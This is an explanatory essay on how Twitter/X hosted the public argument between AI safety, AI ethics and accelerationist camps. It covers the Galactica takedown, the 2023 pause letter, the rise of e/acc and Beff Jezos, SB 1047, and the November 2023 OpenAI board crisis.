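# Twitter/X as the main arena of the AI safety and accelerationist debate

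## Who argued about AI on Twitter, and how the platform carried the argument

Elon Musk bought Twitter, a social network for short public posts, in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. Much of the public argument over whether to slow or speed up the development of artificial intelligence has taken place there since about 2022. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction, want to slow it. Accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as possible and oppose regulating it. A good deal of the argument fits neither side.

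The "AI Twitter" community formed years before Elon Musk bought the platform, mostly to follow and discuss research. Machine-learning researchers announced papers there and argued about the results. Staff at Google, Meta and OpenAI did the same under their own names, so a student could question a company's chief scientist in public and might well get an answer. Investors followed the discussions, as did people who had built reputations over years under pseudonyms. The community also included researchers in AI ethics, who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives*, collected 539,743 English-language tweets with AI ethics hashtags from 2015 through 2022. The real volume must be larger, since people rarely use hashtags when they argue.

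### The camps

In a November 2022 talk, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had gone to OpenAI that year to work on safety, said he had once assumed AI ethics and AI safety were more or less the same field, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks this is overstated, though less than he would like.

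People in AI safety and AI ethics disagree most about how likely it is that someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Those in safety tend to expect this if the technology keeps improving, and they see giving such systems the right goals as an unsolved technical problem. Ethics researchers tend to put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. They see the trouble with AI as social, because it reproduces existing prejudice and inequality, and they hold the companies that build it responsible. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace many of the other disputes back to this one, including how to divide funding and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. They also find a difference in values that would remain if everyone agreed on the odds. People in safety lean utilitarian and count future generations, while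 ethics researchers give priority to people who are badly off now.

Häggström adds accelerationism as a third pole and thinks it is necessary for fully understanding the tension between the other two. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which a few pseudonymous users started on Twitter in 2022.

Dividing the debate into three camps still leaves people out. Bristow and colleagues, who describe the ethics and safety stereotypes mainly to challenge them, also list security professionals, open-source developers, venture investors, libertarians and regulators. They point out that an answer to one of the underlying questions does not settle the others. These questions include whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether talk of extinction helps AI companies sell their products, and whether it is dangerous to publish a model for anyone to download. Gary Marcus, a cognitive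 scientist and one of the most persistent posters on AI Twitter, spent years arguing that language models were overrated, which put him close to the ethics camp. He then signed a letter asking for a pause in AI training, and leading ethics researchers attacked the letter. The subject was sensitive enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some entries from their bibliography to protect the individuals concerned.

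### How a post travels

A post first reaches its author's followers. Anyone who sees it can reply to it, repost it unchanged to their own followers, mention another account with an @ sign to bring its owner into the conversation, or quote the post with their own comment above it. Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, treat these four actions as links that a researcher can use to map an argument.

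Posts in 2022 had a limit of 280 characters, so a longer argument had to be split into a thread, a chain of posts by one author. Users can share any post in a thread on its own, so a bold claim in the second post can reach readers without the qualification in the ninth. Twitter's ranking software also shows posts to people who do not follow the author, choosing largely by how likely each user is to react, and an angry reply counts as a reaction.

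Quote posts turn a disagreement into a pile-on because they change the audience. A reply appears under the original post, where most readers came to read that post, while a quote post goes to the critic's followers, who read the critic's verdict before the post itself and usually don't see the rest of the thread. Some of them quote it again with their own joke, and others click through and reply to the author directly. Each remark may be fairly reasonable, but the author gets hundreds of them in an afternoon, many from people who have read only one post.

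Some people used the same tools politely. On 12 November 2022, Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, explained in a thread why he took extinction risk seriously but doubted that an AI would choose to kill everyone as a means to its goals. The next day Krueger (2022), an AI safety researcher, shared the thread with his followers, saying that it made good points that people in his field underrated, but that he had several significant disagreements with it.

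Spaces are live audio rooms where a host chooses the speakers and other users listen. Early e/acc accounts held them often, which gave scattered pseudonymous users something like regular meetings. In May 2023 Ron DeSantis used one to announce his run for president, but technical faults spoiled the event, as Platformer's *Inside Twitter's failed Space launch* recounts.

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, lets volunteers propose corrections to other people's posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and it appears publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. This works for a doctored screenshot or a misquoted benchmark. But raters are likely to split just as the debaters do over whether anyone could control a superhuman AI, so a note on that question is unlikely to appear.

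*20 Critiques of AI Safety That I Found on Twitter*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, gives some idea of the tone before most people had heard of e/acc. It collected screenshots of people attacking AI safety and called many of the attacks poorly reasoned and some merely personal, but raised the concern that they were reaching the researchers who build AI. In the comments, one reader thought the attacks were mild by Twitter's standards, and another agreed with many of them. A third pointed out that a search would turn up similar tweets about Mother Teresa, which is a fair objection to treating twenty hand-picked posts as representative. A few commenters had noticed e/acc but could not tell what it was. One suspected it was a handful of people posing as a movement. Another, who knew some of the accounts, believed they were genuine but thought it might be wiser not to give them more attention.

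### Galactica, November 2022

On 15 November 2022, Meta's AI division and its Papers with Code team released Galactica, a language model for science, with a public demo. They had trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. It was a strong model for its time. The accompanying paper, *Galactica* (2022), reported a score of 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 8.8% for Google's PaLM, which was more than four times as large. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went beyond these results when he tweeted that a user could type in some text and Galactica would generate a paper with references, formulas "and everything".

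Twitter users tested what Galactica promised to do and mostly ignored the benchmarks. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and got citations to papers that do not exist. He predicted that such text would slip into real submissions and be hard to detect. Marcus reported that 85% of Galactica's encyclopedia entry on him was false. The linguist Emily Bender objected on principle that a language model has information about how words are distributed in its training text but no access to truth. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) gathered these posts on 17 November, two days after the launch.

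Another critic, the journalist Tristan Greene, looked for worse output by asking Meta's model for research papers on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass, and posted the results. *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users are mean* (Greene, 2022) gives his side. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found a different fault in Meta's filters. Searches for "racism", "queer theory" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*.

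Meta took the demo down on the morning of 17 November, with a note thanking the community for its feedback. LeCun wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also linked approvingly to a post in which someone told Marcus that people like him had abused the model and deprived everyone of a useful demo. The next day LeCun told Greene that Greene had obviously not read the paper's section on toxicity, and that it is the job of journalists and academics not to be fooled.

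The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote about the exchange on his blog, in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), and LeCun replied in the comments, where he had room to make a better case. He wrote that Galactica was a research project, more like a very good predictive keyboard than an author, and that most of its critics had never tried it. He compared condemning it over the crushed-glass prompts to banning kitchen knives because people can stab with them. He also said that some of the posts had accused his colleagues of bad intent, and that the team was so distraught that it chose to take the demo down.

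Gelman agreed that people had piled on without using the demo, but he rejected the word "abuse". LeCun had said that the demo existed so that outsiders could find weaknesses, and typing in ugly prompts is one way to find them. Gelman seems right on this point, and Ross Taylor, a member of the Galactica team, later said much the same. In remarks that Willison (2023) reposted a year after the demo, Taylor recalled that eight overstretched people had released a base model without checks. He said they had hoped to learn what scientists would ask it and had relied on four disclaimers about invented facts, but "should have known better".

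Overclaiming and distrust of Meta look like better explanations for what happened to Galactica than false output alone, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November, had the same failing and became one of the fastest-growing services ever. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, blamed Meta for presenting Galactica as a working model when it had the well-known flaws of its kind. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, thought the work impressive but wanted a more careful release. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, he pointed to distrust of Meta. Stability AI had released an image generator with few safeguards the same year and met little criticism.

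The pile-on also affected how Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill out a form to get it because, LeCun explained, people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) reports both his explanation and that somebody leaked Llama's weights on the message board 4chan within a week.

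LeCun was still arguing about Galactica in August 2024. Naik (2024), in *Who Killed Galactica*, reports that he blamed Black, Marcus and the software engineer Grady Booch, and said that language models had helped scientific publishing, contrary to their predictions. But Black had predicted bad text that was hard to spot, and the absence of a visible collapse is weak evidence against that. Naik's article calls the three men "AI doomers", a term for people who fear an AI catastrophe, but Black and Marcus had complained in 2022 about false citations and misinformation.

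### The pause letter, March 2023

Four months later the quarrel between ethics and safety became public. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and labs and outside experts were to use it to write shared safety rules. If the labs would not act quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). On 31 March the institute added that it was not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on products already in use.

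Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and the total later passed 30,000. The signature of Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave the letter scientific credibility. Some early signatures were fake, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* notes that the institute behind the letter then began to verify new ones. No leading lab announced a pause.

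The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models whose authors included Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. In a statement on 31 March, the four endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for machine-made media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from the companies that deploy automated systems and the people those systems hurt. They also objected to the institute behind the letter. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they called it longtermist, meaning that it gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't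 have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Accelerationists objected from the other direction, since they already opposed any pause. Spinellis made a more practical objection in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. He accepted that the risks were real, but argued that a halt at the level of GPT-4 would bind mainly OpenAI and give its competitors, including companies that employed some of the signatories, time to catch up. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

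Häggström cites two preliminary studies on whether attention to extinction risk took attention away from AI ethics. One found that measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose through the rest of 2023. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support work on ethics problems. Neither is conclusive, but both count against the idea that attention to one must come at the expense of the other. Häggström, who says openly that his sympathies are mostly with safety, also finds that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. Bristow and colleagues complicate this by recording complaints that safety people had dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" and gloated over their own press coverage.

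The letter caused a brief spike in talk of AI risk on Twitter. Jess and Bayhan collected four weeks of posts that paired OpenAI or ChatGPT with terms such as "LLM", and tracked the words "risk", "danger" and "harm". Use of these words jumped on 28 March, largely through reposts of a few big accounts, and returned to normal the next day. The average emotional tone stayed slightly positive throughout. The sample is narrow, since people who write "LLM" don't represent the general public. Jess and Bayhan also excluded quote posts, because the added comment can change the sentiment of the original, so their data omit the posts in which people were most likely to attack the letter.

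## Beff Jezos and the rise of effective accelerationism

In May 2022, four pseudonymous Twitter users, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, launched effective accelerationism with a newsletter. Beff Jezos, whose name is a play on Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, announced it in a tweet and became its best-known voice. The movement's name is a dig at effective altruism (EA), which looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of AI safety. Jezos later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a post written mainly to provoke.

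Several people replied by asking what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Gebru, one of the ethics researchers who later attacked the pause letter, called the people behind e/acc "absolutely bonkers". *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic history in The New Atlantis, collects these reactions and traces the group back to the early pandemic, when Jezos was working on machine learning at a large technology company. He and a handful of other users talked late into the night on Spaces. Many of them had similar jobs, found their employers timid and bureaucratic, and used pseudonyms so they could complain without getting in trouble at work. Jezos recalled thinking, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

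### The founders' argument

In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out a doctrine for effective accelerationism in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start with the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about the origin of life, called dissipative adaptation. Under this hypothesis, matter with a steady outside source of energy, such as sunlight, tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of that energy and release it as heat. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work.

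The word "exponentially" comes from a real result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In its simplest form it says:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy that a process produces, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore exponentially unlikely to run backwards. But the theorem only compares a process with its own reversal, so it does not rank possible futures by how much energy a civilization would use. England needed further assumptions to draw conclusions about living things from it.

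Jezos and bayeslord then apply the same idea at larger scales, treating evolution as a special case of this adaptation and intelligence as a faster form of it. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence because it moves resources toward whatever is useful to civilization. Their case against regulation relies on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that rules slow adaptation by reducing variety. They add that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and have to rely on models simple enough for people to understand.

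The point about regulators' ignorance is old and respectable, and it does not depend on the physics. Fisher's theorem offers weaker support. Fisher used "fitness" to mean reproductive success, and the closest equivalent in an economy is the survival and growth of firms, which a cigarette company can achieve while harming its customers.

Many accelerationists also expect market competition among AI systems to achieve most of what AI safety researchers call alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that people would endorse. They reason that a system that harmed its customers would lose business to one that served them. That seems reasonable as long as the systems need customers, but people in AI safety mostly worry about what happens when the systems no longer need them.

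The most notorious line in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Jezos counts himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move into machines to spread to the stars. He and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this. If unconscious machines can outcompete conscious minds, acceleration could end with nobody left to experience anything, which would be a disaster by the founders' own standards.

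The universe's tendencies also don't determine what people ought to do. One reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes a different e/acc manifesto, which says that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If so, it is not obvious why it needs a movement to help it, or why the people trying to slow it are dangerous.

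Bayeslord complained about critics who said that e/acc opposed alignment research. He called such research valuable "reliability engineering" and said that he only wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Most people who used the e/acc label probably didn't share the founders' views about replacing humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and thinks that Jezos's plans could kill everyone, said that roughly 15% did and attributed the figure to surveys. The figure is best treated as a guess because no survey with a known sample seems to support it, though Mowshowitz, as an opponent, had no reason to make e/acc look moderate.

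### From Spaces to investors' profiles

In a Twitter Space in March 2023, the musician Grimes, who knows many people in the technology industry, warned the founders about their tone. "You are freaking people out," she said, adding that they were causing people at non-profits to panic and press for regulation, and that powerful people were watching. The pause letter appeared the same month, although the release of GPT-4 explains it much better than e/acc's posts do.

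The founders could make a calmer case when they had more time. Jezos and bayeslord, both still pseudonymous, debated AI safety with Nathan Labenz in *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, an episode of the Moment of Zen podcast that ran more than two hours. The topics included whether humans are now in the position Neanderthals were once in, and what society loses when it dwells on the dangers of a technology.

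By then supporters were putting "e/acc" in their display names and profiles. The best known were Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* mentioned them in September 2023 and called e/acc the latest obscure philosophy, with many different explanations of what it meant. The New Atlantis also names founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official.

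The label suited Twitter, where a display name appears beside everything its owner posts. An investor who added "e/acc" to their name could advertise the movement without arguing for it. People could also use the label without agreeing with the thermodynamics behind it. In an informal Twitter poll, people who identified with e/acc split about evenly between left and right, though such a poll reaches only those who happen to see it.

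On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a long essay on his firm's website. It listed @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord among its "patron saints" and borrowed their talk of a "techno-capital machine". But he insisted that the machine "is not anti-human" and works for people, whereas the founders of effective accelerationism were willing to see machines replace people. The version of accelerationism that reached the widest audience was therefore much closer to ordinary enthusiasm for technology and markets. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who thought the manifesto's contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth.

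### Forbes names Guillaume Verdon

On 1 December 2023, the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos with recordings of Verdon. Verdon had since left Google and founded Extropic, a startup developing AI hardware that it had said little about in public.

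Forbes defended the decision as in the public interest. Mike Solana, who edits the technology newsletter Pirate Wires and also worked for the venture firm Founders Fund, responded the next day. Pirate Wires (2023) describes an early-stage founder with about 50,000 followers and very little power, who gave Forbes an interview "under extreme emotional duress". Solana had seen emails in which Baker-White said she and her editors had discussed the public interest beforehand, and he took this to mean doxing was a policy of the magazine's technology team. He suspected that Andreessen and Tan were the real targets.

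Mowshowitz, who disagreed with Jezos about nearly everything that mattered to him, condemned Forbes just as firmly. He saw nothing wrong with building a reputation under a pseudonym, even for someone whose policies might wipe out humanity. Everyone he had seen discussing the article was against it. The writer Scott Alexander, who had taken down his own blog in 2020 when The New York Times planned to print his surname, went furthest in opposing it. But Solana reports that Alex Konrad, who had contributed to the article, defended it on X.

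Solana's argument about influence is not very convincing, because two of the most powerful investors in Silicon Valley had the movement's name on their profiles and Andreessen had just named the account as an inspiration. Readers also had a fair interest in knowing that a leading opponent of AI regulation was building an AI hardware company. But nobody had accused Verdon of a crime or of deceiving investors, and Forbes could have reported the conflict of interest without printing his name, so the case for naming him is reasonable but not overwhelming.

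Someone on X proposed a Community Note saying that Forbes had engaged in doxing. The note defined this as publishing personally identifiable information about someone online without their consent, and linked to Wikipedia and two security companies. Much ordinary reporting would count as doxing under that definition, so using it presupposes the answer to the question people were arguing about. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) records that one volunteer rated the note "helpful" on 2 December. The volunteer ticked the boxes for clarity and good sources but not the one for unbiased language. A single vote does not put a note on public display, and it is not known whether X ever displayed this one.

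Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name the next day, declared victory and began to promote Extropic. That same weekend Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration", possibly the movement's first mention by a senior official. Extropic announced $14.1 million in funding the same month, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. Verdon had lost his privacy against his will, but the attention plainly did not harm his public career. By the end of December he was on Lex Fridman's popular podcast, defending billionaires as good allocators of capital.

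### Debates, held and refused

People in AI safety had been trying to get Jezos to argue at length. Most of this account comes from Mowshowitz, a partisan who nonetheless took unusually detailed notes. Jezos first withdrew from a debate with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Then Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose show Jezos had earlier wanted to appear on, offered to hold a debate. Jezos refused and accused Patel of promoting worthless cryptocurrencies. Patel offered to stream it live without a moderator, so that nobody could edit it unfairly, but Jezos still refused.

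He did agree to debate Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture and one of the bluntest advocates of stopping the race to superhuman AI. They talked for hours in early 2024, and the moderator rarely intervened. Leahy spent much of the first two hours examining Jezos's position. Jezos shared much of Leahy's worldview, and at one point conceded that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. Each man accused the other's side of bait and switch. Mowshowitz thought that Jezos often did this himself, switching between defending a modest claim and a sweeping one, but also that Jezos asked excellent questions that Leahy could not always answer.

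In one exchange, Leahy argued that societies must limit competition, and that these limits ultimately rest on the state's power to use force. Jezos warned him at the time that this was a risky way to put it, and they moved on. Afterwards, Jezos told his followers on X that Leahy had been grandstanding, and repeated the charge that he had called for violence. The transcript does not support that charge, because Leahy was describing how law works, though he could easily have chosen another example.

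Mowshowitz described three versions of Jezos, a thoughtful one and a slippery one in the debate and an abusive one on X. The difference suggests that the setting mattered, because Jezos was arguing with Leahy in both places. In conversation, Leahy could object as soon as Jezos misread him. On X, Jezos was addressing his own followers, most of whom had not watched several hours of video. This is only one case, though, and Jezos had presumably chosen his online manner long before any platform's ranking software promoted it.

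Some people in AI safety were as worried about their own side. One said that a tribal conflict, centred on Twitter, was "slowly beginning to set in on our end as well" and could damage both the community's judgement and future policy. The proposed remedy was for safety people to correct bad arguments in public, even when their friends made them. Another thought that nobody could have a meaningful exchange on Twitter and wanted people to leave it. Some also complained about Leahy's combative public persona.

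Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, thought a debate with Jezos would be odd because they did not seem to disagree about what would happen, only about whether it was good. Some readers objected that Jezos cared about consciousness and expected it to survive, so the two did disagree about a matter of fact, which was whether the machines that prevailed would be conscious. This was probably the most useful question for them to debate, but months of insults had obscured it.

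### The uses of pseudonyms and mockery

Pseudonyms let engineers at large companies say things that might have kept them from being promoted, and made a small group of friends look like a mysterious movement. They also meant that nobody could tell how many people were involved or what they had to gain. Anyone could adopt the e/acc label, and Bayeslord and Jezos could not control how it was used, so critics could blame everyone who used it for the most extreme statement by any e/acc account.

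The accelerationists' mockery spread faster than their theory. They called their opponents "doomers" and then "decels", short for decelerationists, which helped make caution look slightly embarrassing among founders and investors. But many of the people they insulted favoured nuclear power and most other new technology, and would have been natural allies on nearly everything except AI. Polls also show that most Americans want more regulation of AI, so presenting the debate as a choice between acceleration and regulation appealed to some users on X but was a poor way to win over the general public.

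AI safety advocates had mocking accounts of their own, including the pseudonymous AI Safety Memes, and e/acc was useful to them as a villain. An opponent who is indifferent to human extinction is easier to attack than an engineer who has heard the arguments but hasn't thought about them. As a result, advocates spent a lot of effort responding to the founders' strangest ideas, but the investors and officials who later fought AI regulation mostly held more conventional ones.

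### SB 1047 and David Sacks

The argument began to have practical stakes in February 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and the state could sue them if the model caused a catastrophe. The lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

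Accelerationists, investors and open-source developers campaigned against SB 1047 on X for months, and LeCun and Ng posted against it repeatedly. One serious objection was that nobody could guarantee what strangers would do with a freely downloadable model, so the bill would discourage companies from releasing one. A cruder claim, that developers could go to prison if someone misused their model, also spread widely. Wiener called it false in a public letter to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The claim had some basis, because the bill made it perjury to lie to the state in safety filings, but legislators removed that provision in August. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, supported the bill, as did Musk.

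The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Neither objection draws much on e/acc ideas. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill through letters and lobbying, and so had several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. X helped turn a state bill into a national cause, but it is hard to credit the posts with the veto when so many powerful people were directly asking for it.

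After Donald Trump won that year's presidential election with the support of Andreessen and other investors, he made one of them, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025 Sacks responded on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described himself as both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into rules that would favour it over competitors. He said the company was principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Accelerationists had been saying much the same about AI companies since 2023, but Sacks said it as a White House official.

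Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later on the company's website. He said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, agreed with the administration on many things, and had no reason to harm startups, which were among its most important customers. The company had supported SB 53, a milder California law that Newsom signed that September, and Amodei pointed out that its main requirements did not apply to companies with annual revenue under $500 million. His argument about startups is a good one. Sacks was right that Anthropic had backed state regulation, but legislators in many states were writing AI bills for their own reasons.

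### The label in 2026

The e/acc name has faded more than the outlook behind it. *What is up with e/acc*, a 2026 LessWrong post, asks whether there are many accelerationists at all and suggests that e/acc may barely exist. It was written after a viewing of *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Jezos gets perhaps the most screen time of any optimist. Journalists need someone to speak against AI safety, and a movement with a colourful founder is easier to film than the indifference of ordinary engineers. The post notes that Verdon is still building a company that promises extremely energy-efficient computing hardware.

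In the replies, one person called e/acc a brief meme that had died, and recalled large London meetups that have since ended, though smaller ones continue under other names. Another suggested that it faded because it gave members nothing to do beyond posting. A self-described accelerationist countered that many accelerationists are still on X but don't always use the label. Others argued that Andreessen, Tan, Sacks and much of Silicon Valley want fast AI development for familiar reasons, such as better medicine, economic growth and a stronger military, and have little interest in replacing humanity.

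## Company news and staff dissent posted on X

### ChatGPT and OpenAI's board

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it on Twitter. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher then on the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, later said on a podcast that nobody had told the board beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She gave this as one example of a pattern, and Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, also reports her accusation that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright.

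Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board at the time of the May 2024 interview, replied that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", according to SCMP's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. He pointed to a law firm's review, which found that the old board did not fire Altman over product safety or the pace of development. He did not dispute what she said about Twitter.

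Toner must have meant the outside directors when she said "the board", since Altman and two other OpenAI executives also had seats. OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT, which it called a research preview and built on a model similar to ones it already sold to developers, so an executive could reasonably have thought the launch didn't need the board's approval. But emailing the outside directors would have taken a minute, and they were supposed to supervise the company on behalf of humanity.

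### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced on the company's website that it had removed Altman because he was not "consistently candid" with it. The statement gave no examples, and the directors added almost nothing in public over the next five days. Altman posted on X that he had loved his time at the company. Greg Brockman, a co-founder whom the board had just removed as chairman, resigned and posted a timeline of the day. He wrote that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had fired Altman on a video call. For a while, the most detailed account available came from Altman's side.

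Accelerationists suggested a motive that evening. Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, told his followers they were at war and called this the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". A Musk fan account wrote that the doomers had won. Verdon, still posting as Beff Jezos, predicted that nobody would trust doomers again, and Andreessen posted "E/Acc!" Dodds collects these reactions in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*.

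They had some grounds for suspicion. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how fast to commercialise the technology. But a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that extinction risk played little part, and that the directors mainly feared Altman was gathering power and escaping their oversight. Toner later gave much the same explanation. The board's side might have wanted to play down an unpopular motive, but the review Taylor cited also found that safety was not the cause, and Altman's side had no reason to dislike that review.

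On Saturday Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team. Employees, including Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive the day before, quoted the post with a single heart each. Altman replied with hearts. The posts were public, so anyone, including the directors, could count them.

Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge, which he said he would never wear again. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced on X that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at his company. OpenAI's staff began posting the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

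Sutskever publicly changed sides on Monday morning. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote, and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. He also signed a letter from employees that the journalist Kara Swisher posted on X. The signatories demanded that the directors resign, complained that the board had given no evidence against Altman, and said that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed. The share soon passed 90%, according to Ettinger in *‘I will do everything I can to reunite the company’*.

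That day, Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, asked on X whether the board meeting had been legal. Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who sent him a CV. Shear posted that he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. By then, accelerationists had spent three days blaming the doomers.

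Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced on X that it had agreed in principle to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman, kept his, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Brockman posted a photograph of smiling staff with the words "We are so back".

### What brought Altman back

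Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, credits Altman's return to the threat of a mass departure, which Nadella made believable by guaranteeing everyone a job. This seems right. Microsoft also supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on, so the board could not easily have rebuilt the company without its help. Investors wanted Altman back, and many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion.

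The threat to leave may have been weaker than it looked. The signatories wrote in one place that they "may" resign and in another that they would leave imminently. Some employees later told reporters that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft, though at least one colleague disputed this. The board had to decide without knowing how many would leave, and the number is still unknown.

X probably helped most with coordination. If ten people resign from a company of 700, they mainly hurt themselves, but if nearly everyone resigns, there is no company left. Employees deciding whether to sign the letter therefore wanted to know what the others would do, and they could roughly tell from the hearts posted on X two days before it appeared. People who posted nothing also became noticeable, which must have put pressure on those who had doubts about Altman. But OpenAI's staff mostly worked in one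 city and had an internal chat, so they could have organised the letter without X, though perhaps a little more slowly. Even Sutskever's change of mind, which seemed to happen on Twitter, followed emotional conversations with colleagues, according to press reports.

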